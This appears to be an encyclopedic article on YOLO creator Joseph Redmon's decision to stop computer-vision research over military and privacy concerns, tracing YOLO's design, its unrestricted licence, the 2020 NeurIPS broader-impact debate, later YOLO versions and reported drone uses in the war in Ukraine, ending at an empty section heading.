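# Joseph Redmon's decision to stop computer-vision research over military and privacy uses

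## YOLO and Redmon's early warnings, 2015 to 2019

In February 2020 Joseph Redmon, a graduate student at the University of Washington, announced on Twitter that they had stopped doing research in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video, because of its military applications and its effects on privacy. The announcement drew attention because Redmon had created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), one of the most widely used systems for finding objects in images. Machine-learning researchers were also debating at the time how responsible they were for the social consequences of their papers. Redmon had been raising these concerns publicly since 2018. Understanding them requires some knowledge of what YOLO does, how fast it runs, and the terms on which it was available.

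### How YOLO finds objects

An image classifier can simply label a street photograph "bus", but an object detector has to find each object in the photograph, draw a box around it and name its class. Before YOLO, researchers mostly built detectors out of classifiers. R-CNN, a leading system of the time, first used a separate procedure to propose about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain objects. A neural network then extracted features from those regions, a second program scored them, a third adjusted the boxes, and a last step removed duplicates. Engineers had to tune every stage separately, and the whole process took more than 40 seconds per image.

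Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, replaced the chain with a single neural network that processes the whole image in one pass. The program resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of S × S cells. The cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting it. For each cell, the network predicts B boxes, each with five numbers: two for the position of its centre, two for its width and height, and one confidence score. It also predicts C class probabilities per cell, the chances that an object in that cell, if there is one, is a dog, a car and so on.

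Redmon and colleagues defined the confidence score as the probability that a box contains any object, multiplied by the box's intersection over union (IOU), which measures how well it fits the object. IOU is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect box has an IOU of 1, and a box that misses the object entirely has an IOU of 0. Multiplying the confidence score by a class probability gives the box's final score for that class.

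For PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs labelled with 20 classes of object, YOLO used a 7 × 7 grid with two boxes per cell. Each cell yields 30 numbers, five for each box and one for each class, so the full output is 7 × 7 × 30 = 1,470 numbers describing 98 boxes. Suppose the centre of a dog lies in one of the cells, and the network gives one of that cell's boxes a confidence of 0.8 and the class "dog" a probability of 0.9. The box's score for "dog" is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The program discards boxes with low scores and merges near-duplicates to produce the final detections.

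Most cells in most pictures contain no object, and during training their errors would have outweighed those from the cells that do. Redmon and colleagues therefore multiplied the weight of errors in box position and size by five and halved the weight of confidence errors in boxes with no object.

One pass over 98 boxes is much less work than 2,000 regions and several programs. On a Titan X, a powerful desktop graphics card, YOLO processed 45 images a second, and a smaller version processed 155. But YOLO was less accurate than some slower detectors. Accuracy is usually measured by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds most of the objects of each class and raises few false alarms. On PASCAL VOC 2007, YOLO scored 63.4. Fast R-CNN, a quicker successor to R-CNN, scored 70.0 but needed two seconds per image, and Faster R-CNN scored 73.2 at seven images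 a second. YOLO was far more accurate than the detectors that already ran in real time, the best of which scored 26.1.

YOLO often placed boxes inaccurately, and it did poorly at detecting small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds, because each grid cell could predict only two boxes and one class. But it mistook background for an object less than half as often as Fast R-CNN did.

### Version 3 and its speed

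Redmon made two more versions. Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, reported a score of 57.9 AP50 in 51 milliseconds per image, against 57.5 in 198 milliseconds for RetinaNet, a rival detector. That is roughly twenty images a second against five. (Ali Farhadi was Redmon's doctoral adviser.)

AP50 is average precision under a lenient rule that counts a detection as correct if it has the right class and its box has an IOU of at least 0.5 with the true box. A predicted box of exactly the right size can be shifted sideways by a third of its width and still have an IOU of 0.5. The COCO image collection also has a stricter measure, which averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On that measure YOLOv3 scored 33.0, while two RetinaNet models in the same comparison scored 39.1 and 40.8. Those two were also ahead on AP50, with 59.1 and 61.1. So YOLOv3 matched one RetinaNet model in about a quarter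 of the time, but it did not match the best ones.

Redmon and Farhadi defended the lenient measure by citing a finding that people struggle to tell an IOU of 0.3 from one of 0.5. In an appendix, Redmon cheerfully admitted that the attack on the stricter measure began as a way to make a middling result look good. The defence still has some merit, because a person who wants to count zebras or follow one car through traffic can use a box that is slightly off.

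Such a person cannot tolerate delay. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 centimetres in 51 milliseconds, nearly three metres in 198, and more than half a kilometre in the 40 seconds that R-CNN took. A detector that slow can sort an archive of photographs but can't steer or follow anything. Redmon and colleagues had noticed in 2015 that YOLO was fast enough for such uses. When they connected it to a webcam, it behaved like a tracking system, detecting objects as they moved and changed in appearance, although it still processed each frame separately.

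The computing power a detector needed mattered as much as its speed. According to the survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018), region-based detectors were too demanding for the mobile and wearable devices of the time, so researchers turned to one-stage designs like YOLO. Jack Clark wrote in *NATO designs a cyber-defense AI*, an April 2018 issue of the newsletter Import AI, that YOLO let hobbyists run near state-of-the-art detectors on phones, or on embedded chips paired with webcams. However, the headline timings all come from a desktop graphics card. An ordinary processor takes seconds rather than milliseconds per image, according to Stéphane Charette's *Darknet/YOLO FAQ*. For weak hardware, Redmon offered a smaller model, Tiny YOLOv3, which Darknet's *YOLO* page recommends for "constrained environments".

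A small drone has little power to spare and may have a poor radio link, so it benefits greatly from a detector efficient enough to run on board. An efficient detector also helps an operator with hundreds of street cameras, because the cost of computing rises with every camera. It helps cars and camera traps in nature reserves as well.

### Dual use

A technology that serves both civilian and military or otherwise harmful ends is usually called dual-use. Many technologies are, including trucks, but YOLO is unusually so because almost nothing in its design ties it to a purpose. The objects it detects depend on its training images, which a user can change. Charette, who maintains a current version of the software, describes training a detector for stop signs on about thirty images. The FAQ's examples of typical set-ups include a traffic camera over an intersection, a security camera in a parking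 lot and a camera drone flying outdoors, and it distinguishes them by how many training images the user will need.

YOLO also coped well with pictures unlike those in its training set. Redmon and colleagues tested this by having detectors trained on photographs find people in Picasso's paintings. YOLO's average precision was 53.3, while R-CNN's fell to 10.4. The researchers rightly presented this as evidence of generality, and nothing suggests that they had surveillance in mind. Their introduction mentions cars that drive without specialised sensors, devices that describe a scene to the user, and responsive robots. A decade later, *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists video surveillance alongside driving and robotics as common applications.

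### The terms of release

Redmon published YOLO in Darknet, a neural-network program they began writing in 2013. Redmon (2013) described Darknet as open source, fast and easy to install. Users could download the code and the trained weights, the numbers a network has learned, so they could start without training anything.

Darknet is in the public domain under a text that Redmon named the "YOLO LICENSE". Neither the code nor the weights carry any obligation, according to LibreYOLO, a software project that redistributes the first version. Redmon also added several alternative licences, some standard and some jokes. One of them, Sam Hocevar's *DO WHAT THE FUCK YOU WANT TO PUBLIC LICENSE* (2004), has a single condition, which repeats the title. A short file from June 2017, the *META-LICENSE* (2017), covers them all. Hugging Face's copy allows any and all licences to be "applied to the software",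 singly or together, and refers anyone troubled by the resulting paradoxes to "a local faith leader, hermit, or guru".

Unlike some software licences, Redmon's joking terms forbade no particular use, so an army or a police force needed no permission and Redmon had no right to refuse it. Redmon also could not take the software back. The web address that once held the first version's weights no longer works, but LibreYOLO retrieved the file from the Internet Archive and published it again. By April 2024 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, counted 21,308 forks of Redmon's Darknet, which are copies that other users had made on the code-hosting site GitHub.

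### The warnings

The first warning came in April 2018, at the end of the YOLOv3 paper. The paper has a joking tone from its opening lines, where Redmon says he spent much of the year on Twitter, and its last section begins with more complaints about accuracy scores. Redmon and Farhadi then raised what they called a better question: what researchers would do with these detectors now that they had them. They noted that many people in the field worked at Google and Facebook, and wrote sarcastically that at least the technology wouldn't be used to harvest and sell personal information, then pretended to be surprised that this was exactly the plan. They wrote with the same sarcasm about the military, the other big funder of vision research, and the use of technology to kill people.

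A footnote to the sentence about the military says that "the author" is funded by Google and the Office of Naval Research, which pays for research on behalf of the US Navy. Redmon was mocking their own funders. The 2015 paper had already acknowledged grants from the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation, as well as an Allen Distinguished Investigator Award, and one of its four authors, Ross Girshick, worked at Facebook's AI laboratory. The Navy grant doesn't show that the Navy ever used YOLO, but it does show that a military body had supported the research since the first version, and that Redmon couldn't treat military interest as somebody else's problem.

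After the jokes, Redmon and Farhadi turned serious. They hoped that most people were using computer vision for harmless things, such as counting zebras in a national park or tracking a cat around the house. But they wrote that others were already putting it to "questionable use", and that researchers had "a responsibility to at least consider the harm our work might be doing" and to look for ways to reduce it. This was a modest demand, since they said nothing about stopping the research. In the same paper, they told readers where to download a more accurate detector than the last one, on the same unrestricted terms. Clark, who admired the paper's honesty, concluded more bluntly that bad people would also use such a broadly useful tool, and took the closing section as a sign that Redmon and Farhadi knew this.

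Redmon also took the subject to a general audience in 2018, in a talk titled *Computers can see. Now what?* at TEDxGateway, an independently organised event in Mumbai. According to *Code No Evil*, a report in the AI newsletter The Batch, Redmon told the audience of having been "horrified" to learn that the US Army was using Redmon's algorithms to help battlefield drones track targets, and urged listeners to make sure that technology serves good ends. By contrast, the published summary of Redmon's 2017 TED talk, which included a live demonstration of YOLO, mentions self-driving cars, robotics and cancer detection.

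The claim that the Army was using Redmon's work is the most specific in any of the warnings, but the evidence for it is thin. The published description of Redmon's *Computers can see. Now what?* is more cautious than the newsletter. It describes the military getting "interested in using computer vision for drone warfare", which could mean anything from a research proposal to a weapon in the field, and Redmon beginning to question research that "reinforces harmful structures of power". Neither account names a drone, an Army programme or a version of YOLO. It seems well supported that Redmon believed the Army was using the work and was shaken by it, but how far the use had gone is much less clear. The claim is technically plausible because following a moving object from the air requires the kind of speed that YOLO had. The licence also meant that the Army had no reason to ask before using it.

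The description also goes further than the YOLOv3 paper, which placed the problem with particular users whom researchers could hope to avoid. The phrase "structures of power" places it in the institutions that pay for research and profit from it. A researcher who sees it that way has less reason to think that choosing projects carefully will be enough.

Redmon told the story again in Raw Data's *Training Computers to See* (2019), an eighteen-minute podcast episode of 14 November from Stanford University, the audio producer PRX and the Sloan Foundation. The episode covers the history of computer vision and its expected benefits, including aids for the blind and better reading of medical images. It then turns to Redmon's experience of seeing their creation put to uses they had "never envisioned". Its producers described these as applications that "might, quite literally, be used to kill". This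 wording doesn't establish how far the technology was actually used this way, which was also unclear in 2018.

By then Redmon had probably already stopped the research. In *The Real AI Alignment Problem*, Redmon (2026) wrote of "leaving AI research after YOLOv3", and the publication list on the same website skips from 2018 to 2026. The podcast's producers still introduced Redmon as a computer vision researcher.

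## The announcement of February 2020 and the debate it started

Redmon made his decision public in a reply to someone else's argument about new rules for papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning research conferences. The conference had announced the rules on Wednesday 19 February 2020. The disputed rule, set out in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020), required all authors to include a broader impact statement, a section discussing the possible positive and negative social consequences of their work. The conference could also reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, for example if its methods or data reinforced unfair bias, or if it had "a primary purpose of harm or injury". Michael Littman, the communications chair, confirmed in an email quoted in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* that the conference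 would publish the statements with the papers.

### The exchange on Twitter

The AI news site Synced gives the fullest account of what followed in *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*. Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student in machine learning at Cambridge, tweeted that the statements might also help authors to "rethink/realise whether their work is worth submitting". Roger Grosse, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that someone should not submit for such reasons. His challenge was fair, because asking authors to reconsider has little point if nobody can name a paper they ought to withhold.

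Redmon replied on 20 February with their own example, tweeting, "I stopped doing CV research because I saw the impact my work was having." The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* reproduces the tweet. Redmon had enjoyed the research but eventually could no longer ignore what it meant for warfare and privacy.

This did not strictly answer Grosse's question, which was about a paper that an author should hold back. Redmon described giving up a whole line of research after the papers were out. The new rule would hardly have stopped YOLO, because the 2015 paper proposed peaceful uses and nobody could have said that its primary purpose was harm.

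Redmon did offer an example closer to what Grosse wanted, but two reports disagree about what it was. According to Synced, Redmon said that facial recognition had more downside than upside, and that nobody would develop it if enough researchers thought about its broader impact. *Code No Evil* quotes the phrase "almost no upside and enormous downside risk" but applies it to computer vision as a whole, as Redmon's reason for quitting. Synced's version is very probably right, because it makes the remark a direct reply to Grosse and fits what Redmon had written in the YOLOv3 paper. That paper presented counting zebras as a perfectly good use of a detector, which Redmon would not have written if he thought the entire field had almost no upside.

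Facial recognition identifies a particular person, whereas YOLO detects people without identifying them. This difference affects how broadly Redmon's position should be read. According to Synced, Redmon thought only that facial recognition should not exist and, separately, could not live with the military and privacy consequences of their own, more general work.

The news surprised people outside the thread too. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the deep-learning teaching group fast.ai, called it "huge" in a tweet that the student essay *Ethical Concerns with Computer Vision* quotes. He credited YOLO and another detector, SSD, with setting much of the direction of modern object detection, and added, "I've never seen anything quite like this before." He did not say in the tweet whether Redmon was right to stop.

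### When Redmon stopped

The Decoder reported the decision as new, but Redmon's tweet was in the past tense. According to Synced, Redmon was by then a member of the University of Washington's programming languages and software engineering lab, which suggests that Redmon had already changed fields. Redmon's website also lists an introduction to Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

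Clark (2020), in *Import AI 201*, writes that Redmon "said" in 2019 that they had stopped. This looks like a mistake, since Clark also places the fourth version of YOLO "a few months later", and that version came out in April 2020. Redmon made the decision sometime between the YOLOv3 paper of April 2018 and the tweet, probably well before the tweet. So the NeurIPS rule prompted Redmon to talk about the decision but had no part in causing it.

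### Whether authors can leave the forecasting to specialists

Grosse went on to argue that predicting the social effects of AI is hard and requires expertise, so professional researchers and organisations should do it instead of the people who write technical papers. The argument also assumes that most authors lack this expertise and that somebody who has it will take on the job.

Redmon replied that "it's hard and other people can do it for us" was "a really bad argument" for not having to think about the social impact of one's work. His paraphrase was harsher than what Grosse had said, since a researcher can want specialists to do the forecasting and still think about the consequences. But Redmon had found the weak step in the argument, which was to conclude that something isn't one's job because it is difficult.

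Later interviews support Grosse on the difficulty. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. Nine worked mainly in AI or related areas. One language researcher said it was "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" without seeing how a system works in the real world. A new faculty member felt responsible but also "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". Redmon's experience also suggests that harms are hard to predict. The 2015 paper contains no hint of battlefield drones, and by Redmon's account they stopped because of what they saw happening.

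The premise that somebody else will do the job is much weaker. Several of the academics whom Do and colleagues interviewed relied on institutional review boards, the university committees that approve research on human subjects. US rules forbid those boards to review a project's consequences for society at large, and many AI projects never reach them because the research involves no human participants. Companies have a similar gap. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2025), Deng, Barocas and Vaughan interviewed 25 industry researchers in summer 2023 and found that they passed responsibility to product teams. Yet the researchers often could not tell when or how those teams would use their work, and had little say in it.

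In practice, then, when a researcher leaves the question to others, often nobody takes it up. Even a willing specialist would need the researcher's help. Somebody had to point out that YOLO was fast enough to follow a moving target, and its developers were the first to know.

### Staying, speaking out or changing subject

Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford and former Google Brain intern, objected for a different reason. He thought Redmon, as a respected figure in computer vision, might have raised awareness instead of abandoning the research. *Code No Evil* similarly suggested that a researcher who leaves may achieve less than one who stays and steers the field towards good uses. *Ethical Concerns with Computer Vision* argued that human curiosity will lead people to develop the technology anyway, so it is better to have ethically concerned people among them. The Decoder found the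 same view among other AI researchers, along with the belief that the field would carry on without Redmon.

This argument holds only if people listen to insiders more than to outsiders. Redmon had already spoken as an insider in the YOLOv3 paper, the TEDx talk and the Raw Data podcast, but none of these seems to have drawn as much attention as the news that Redmon had left. Zakka's suggestion also does not account for researchers' need to keep publishing to maintain their standing in a technical field. A better YOLO released on the same terms as before would have been available to the people Redmon was worried about.

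The best evidence for working from within comes from Google. In 2018 some 3,000 employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense computer-vision project, and Google then decided not to renew the contract (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). But the petitioners were numerous and their employer could turn away a customer, while Redmon was one graduate student who had already made his software available to everyone.

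More recent testimony suggests that junior researchers still have little room to steer research. *Abstracted Away* (2026) is partly a first-hand account by early-career researchers who became uneasy about military and surveillance uses of computer vision. They write that these uses were in the news, but the research discussions around them still focused on benefits. When they took their doubts to more established colleagues, the advice they got mostly showed how tightly the dominant research agendas constrained everyone. This is one group's experience and is little evidence of how common the problem is. But it does describe the position of researchers much less famous than Redmon, and they would have to do most of the steering.

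Others in the thread suggested that Redmon confine his work to an area such as medical imaging. That would have kept a skilled researcher in a field with obvious benefits, and Synced records no reply from Redmon. Whether this restriction would have met the concern depends on what he produced. A model trained to find tumours in scans is not much use to an army, but anyone with suitable training images can use a faster general method for finding objects, even if its inventor tested it only on scans. *Abstracted Away* likewise says that vision research done for benign purposes, or for no particular purpose, can also serve oppression.

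### The belief that science is neutral

Redmon also said they had once believed that "science was apolitical and research objectively moral and good" whatever the subject, a view they now found humiliating. People who hold this view usually reason that research produces knowledge, which by itself hurts nobody, and that the blame for any harm belongs to those who decide how to use it. None of the people Synced names defended this view, and it entered the debate only as one Redmon had given up.

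The first premise does not fit YOLO well. Redmon had published working software and trained weights as well as knowledge, which spared users most of the work of turning an idea into a running system. The US Navy had also helped fund the research, and funders have their own reasons for choosing what to support. An army is still responsible for aiming its weapons, but the person who supplied the detector may also bear some responsibility.

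Researchers hold versions of the neutral view, although they tend to attribute it to colleagues. One doctoral student told Do and colleagues that some scientists do their research and "then let policymakers or someone else think". Another participant had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The participant had not foreseen this and did nothing about it, but had made peace with it because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

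Redmon was not the first in the field to reject neutrality. In December 2019, two months before the tweet, *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence* argued that machine-learning researchers and engineers share a responsibility to weigh ethics when they choose what to work on and for which organisation. Redmon was unusual in giving up a successful line of work over ethical concerns.

### How widely researchers shared the concern

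The best measure of opinion at the time is a survey that closed four months before Redmon's tweet, so his announcement could not have influenced the answers. Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire between 16 September and 13 October 2019. Each respondent saw two of three military applications, chosen at random, and said whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on them.

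Among respondents, 58% strongly opposed lethal autonomous weapons, 20% surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% military logistics. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the averages were −1.3, −0.3 and 0.5. Researchers therefore objected much more to particular uses than to the military itself, although they did not trust it much either. Respondents working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to act in the public interest on AI at 0.73 out of 3, compared with 1.56 among the American public.

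Many respondents said they would act on their objections. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. The question was hypothetical, and respondents risked nothing by saying they would resign. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and their publications were less cited.

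None of the questions quite describes Redmon's situation. Zhang and colleagues asked about people who work on a weapon or a surveillance tool, but Redmon had worked on a general detector that others could put into one. A respondent could strongly oppose autonomous weapons and still see nothing wrong with publishing YOLO. The low figure for surveillance also suggests that Redmon's privacy concern had less support among other researchers than his military one, at least where intelligence agencies were the users.

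The survey is now seven years old, and AI has since become a routine part of war. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) compares public support for different military uses of AI, using answers that the polling company Ipsos collected in January 2026 from 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Because the poll covered the public instead of researchers, it cannot show whether researchers have become more or less willing to work on military AI.

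Interviews give a better idea of what researchers do about their concerns day to day, which is usually little. All 20 academics who spoke to Do and colleagues said considering unintended consequences was important, but none did so proactively. Ten said they spent too little time on it, and four said they spent none. They blamed the lack of an established method and the pressure to publish quickly, and several thought good intentions made harm unlikely. Deng and colleagues heard about similar pressures in industry, where company cultures rewarded innovation and speed. Both studies used small samples chosen for variety, so the counts don't show how common these views and habits are across the profession.

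Eighteen of the 20 academics had seen their own work have unintended consequences. Most responded by repairing or adjusting something, but three dropped a project or an idea. Redmon likewise released his work, discovered its consequences and responded, but his response went much further.

### What became of the NeurIPS requirement

Skoularidou had hoped that the statements would make authors think again before submitting, but the early evidence was discouraging. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference, about the first round. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), the respondents showed "nonchalance" towards the statement and called it a "burden", and most had spent less than two hours on it.

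A doctoral student complained to Do and colleagues that the statements get researchers to think about consequences while writing up a study, not while designing it, and that two hours at the end of a project is a poor time to ask whether the project should exist. Another called the statements a bandage on a deeper wound, because reviewers seldom took them seriously when deciding whether to accept a paper. However, Zhang and colleagues note that NeurIPS did reject four papers on ethical grounds in 2020, out of roughly ten thousand submissions.

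NeurIPS required the separate statement for one year. In 2021 it moved the question of negative social impact into a longer checklist on responsible research, meant to give authors more guidance and flexibility. Deng and colleagues list several other conferences that introduced similar requirements, including CVPR, the computer-vision conference where Redmon had presented YOLO.

NeurIPS (2026) still requires authors to complete the checklist, but does not require a section titled "broader impacts". Authors should still consider possible negative effects on society, and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. NeurIPS (2026) also asks reviewers in its datasets track to reward, not punish, authors for being open about such effects. NeurIPS (2026) still uses ethics reviewers and advertised for more in its May newsletter.

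The NeurIPS code of ethics now explicitly covers Redmon's two concerns, weapons and surveillance. NeurIPS refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems" and asks contributors to consider whether anyone could foreseeably use their technology to injure or kill, including through misuse. It also says that nobody should use surveillance to predict protected characteristics, such as race or sexuality, or to endanger people's well-being.

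YOLO would pass the weapons test as easily in 2026 as in 2020, because its primary goal was to find objects quickly. The code's advice on releasing models would have been harder for Redmon to satisfy. It recommends licences that state a model's intended use and limitations, and safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse, such as making users agree to a code of conduct before getting access. Redmon had put YOLO in the public domain with no conditions, and by February 2020 it was too late to add any.

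## What became of YOLO after Redmon left, 2020 to 2026

The researchers who expected the field to carry on without Redmon were relying on the replaceability argument, the idea that one researcher's withdrawal changes little because others will do the same work. The argument holds only if other people can and want to do the work, and would finish it about as soon and about as well as the person who left. Their version must also be usable for the same harmful purposes, and the withdrawal must not discourage any of them from doing the work.

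Redmon said that nobody would develop facial recognition if enough researchers thought about its broader impact. His remark answers the replaceability argument, which assumes that everyone else's behaviour is fixed. If everyone reasons that way, a profession may build a system that few of its members want, because each expects the others to build it anyway. The members could prevent the system by refusing together, even if any one of them who refused alone could be replaced.

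It is hard for researchers to keep a system from appearing by refusing to build it, because a single team's release is enough. If twenty teams could build the system and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all twenty refuse is about 12% (0.9^20). Even if each team has a 99% chance of refusing, there is still about a one in five chance that the system appears. In practice, researchers influence one another, and a well-known refusal may make others more likely.

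### YOLOv4 and the quarrel over the name

Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao published YOLOv4 on 23 April 2020, nine weeks after Redmon's tweet. According to Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy*, it scored 43.5 on COCO's stricter accuracy measure and 65.7 on the looser one, AP50, at about 65 images a second on a Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics card. YOLOv3 had scored 33.0 and 57.9. Anyone with one good gaming card could train the new version. Synced reported "the relief of many" in the field and praised open-source software for outlasting its creator's involvement.

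Redmon commented briefly on the successor. Roboflow, a company that makes computer-vision tools, recounts in its post *Responding to the Controversy about YOLOv5* that Redmon praised on Twitter the amount of work Bochkovskiy had put into Darknet. Redmon said of the new version and its branding that it "doesn't matter what I think", and the licence had indeed left Redmon no say over the code. The praise was a courteous remark about Bochkovskiy's effort, and it would be a stretch to read it as approval of further research.

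The next version, YOLOv5, was more controversial. Glenn Jocher, who had no connection with Redmon, had written a popular version of YOLOv3 in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit. According to release notes from his company, Ultralytics (2020), work on a new family of models began on 1 April, three weeks before YOLOv4 came out. Ultralytics made the models public in late May. Critics objected to YOLOv5's benchmarks and marketing and doubted that it was a true successor to YOLOv4, while some people considered YOLOv3 the last real YOLO. Clark thought it mattered more that several developers were now advancing a system whose creator had stopped for ethical reasons.

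Nobody had the authority to settle the question, and the name spread. In *Defensible Machine Learning Model Naming* (2022), Rickard counted almost a dozen models that different authors had called YOLO. The version numbers no longer followed a single line of development. Wang, Bochkovskiy and Liao published YOLOv7 in July 2022, two months before a different team published its paper on YOLOv6. YOLOv12 followed in February 2025, and Ultralytics announced YOLO26 just seven months later, so the 26 is not a count of versions.

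### What the two-month gap can show

This history strongly supports the first two premises. Capable people were available and wanted to do the work. Bochkovskiy had already built the Windows version of YOLO, and Jocher had rewritten YOLOv3.

The nine weeks between Redmon's tweet and YOLOv4, however, are a poor measure of how quickly others replaced him. Bochkovskiy and colleagues had probably begun before the tweet, since they could hardly have designed, trained and tested YOLOv4 in nine weeks. Redmon had probably also stopped his research well before he announced that he had.

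Redmon released the first three versions of YOLO in June 2015, December 2016 and April 2018, at intervals of eighteen and sixteen months. The fourth came out twenty-four months after the third. At the old pace, Redmon would have released it between August and October 2019, so the departure may have delayed the series by six to eight months. This is guesswork, because Redmon had called YOLOv3 "an incremental improvement" and might never have made a fourth version, or might have made a much better one.

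The effect on other people is even harder to observe. The list of YOLO versions would not show that a student read the tweet and chose a different subject, or that an engineer turned down a surveillance project. The steady supply of new detectors shows that Redmon did not persuade enough people to halt the work, though Redmon may have persuaded some.

Bochkovskiy and Jocher both started from code and designs that Redmon had given away. Their success shows how easily others can continue the work of someone who has published everything, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened if Redmon had kept YOLO private in 2015. Even then the delay might have been short, since other researchers soon produced SSD, which also finds objects in a single pass. Still, the argument that others will do the work anyway is stronger against a researcher who stops after releasing it, as Redmon did, than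 against one who never releases it.

### Open-source vision models in the war in Ukraine

The best evidence on whether YOLO's successors enabled the harms that worried Redmon comes from particular weapons used in the war in Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for the center's March 2025 report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Bondar found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drone strikes that reached their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

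These figures come from interviews, some of them with people whose companies sell the equipment, and not from a controlled trial. Bondar describes the improvement as three to four times, which is cautious because going from 20% to 70% is already 3.5 times, and the midpoints of the two ranges give five.

Most of this gain comes from tracking a target, which a program can do without recognising what the object is. In a typical system, the pilot flies the drone by video link and picks a target. An onboard computer then follows the target in the camera image and steers the last stretch, so the drone keeps going if jamming cuts the radio link or the pilot's hands shake. One Ukrainian company sells a module for this, with a camera and a small computer, for $50 to $100.

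An object detector first finds and identifies the truck. The Ukrainian firm ZIR System sells a module that detects targets automatically and locks on to them from a kilometre away. The objects it recognises include tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars.

Ukrainian engineers saved time and money by starting from existing computer-vision models. Bondar said in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that most of the guidance algorithms derive from free open-source models, which developers retrained on classified footage, often for one type of drone or one sector of the front. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones produced that year, although Bondar cautioned that the true number might be much higher.

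The Ukrainian study never mentions YOLO, so it does not show that Redmon's work or any successor guided those drones. But Ukrainians have used YOLO for this purpose in smaller projects. Root-Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones* describes a developer who gave himself 48 hours to train two models for small attack drones, using Ultralytics's YOLO software. The first prototype ran on YOLOv8.

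A bachelor's thesis from Kyiv, Solovei's *Training YOLO Models for Real-Time Object Detection on UAV* (2025), shows more clearly what retraining involves. Solovei took the smallest YOLOv8 model, already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on public images of tanks and armoured vehicles. Solovei reports that its mean average precision at the lenient threshold rose from 30.5 to 73.6. The starting score was low partly because the everyday photographs have no class for tanks. Solovei also added images of civilians and their vehicles to address ethical concerns, presumably so that the model would learn to tell them from military targets. Neither project proves that a unit at the front used the result, but together they show that turning a free general-purpose detector into a military one takes little work.

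Since then the use of AI in Ukrainian drones has grown quickly. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that by 2026 units were striking targets with more than 70 systems based on AI and computer vision, and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have AI capabilities. Developers can train models on five million labelled frames of battlefield video. According to the ministry, a human operator still makes the final decision on each target.

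### The Russian drone that reportedly runs YOLOv5

The most direct link between YOLO and a weapon in the field is the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reported that Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that the new drone, in use on the Sumy front, could search for and select targets by itself. In April 2026, Bondar wrote in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the drone "reportedly runs a trained YOLOv5 neural network".

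V2U drones that Ukrainians recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other way to contact an operator, so nobody could approve a target after launch. In one reported case from May 2025, seven V2Us detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon and keeps developing it despite civilian casualties. In the Ukrainian study a year earlier, Bondar had found no such autonomy on the battlefield.

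It is uncertain whether the V2U uses YOLOv5. Bondar also writes that the V2U recognises vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which is an odd description of YOLOv5 because a YOLO detector classifies each object it locates. Still, the claim fits a wider pattern, as CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from February 2026, lists YOLO among the freely available models that Russian developers adapt for military use.

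If the report is right, it supports both Redmon's fear and the replaceability argument. An autonomous weapon used a descendant of YOLO to choose its targets, but Jocher's company had developed that descendant after Redmon left, and Redmon could not have prevented it by staying away from the field. The descendant is linked to Redmon's own work by its name, its one-pass design and Jocher's rewrite of the YOLOv3 code.

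None of this means that detectors decide the war. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War argued in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that AI had not yet transformed the battlefield. But AI's role is growing. By October 2026 both armies were using AI-powered drones, and Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy had warned AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year.

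### Mine clearance and self-defence

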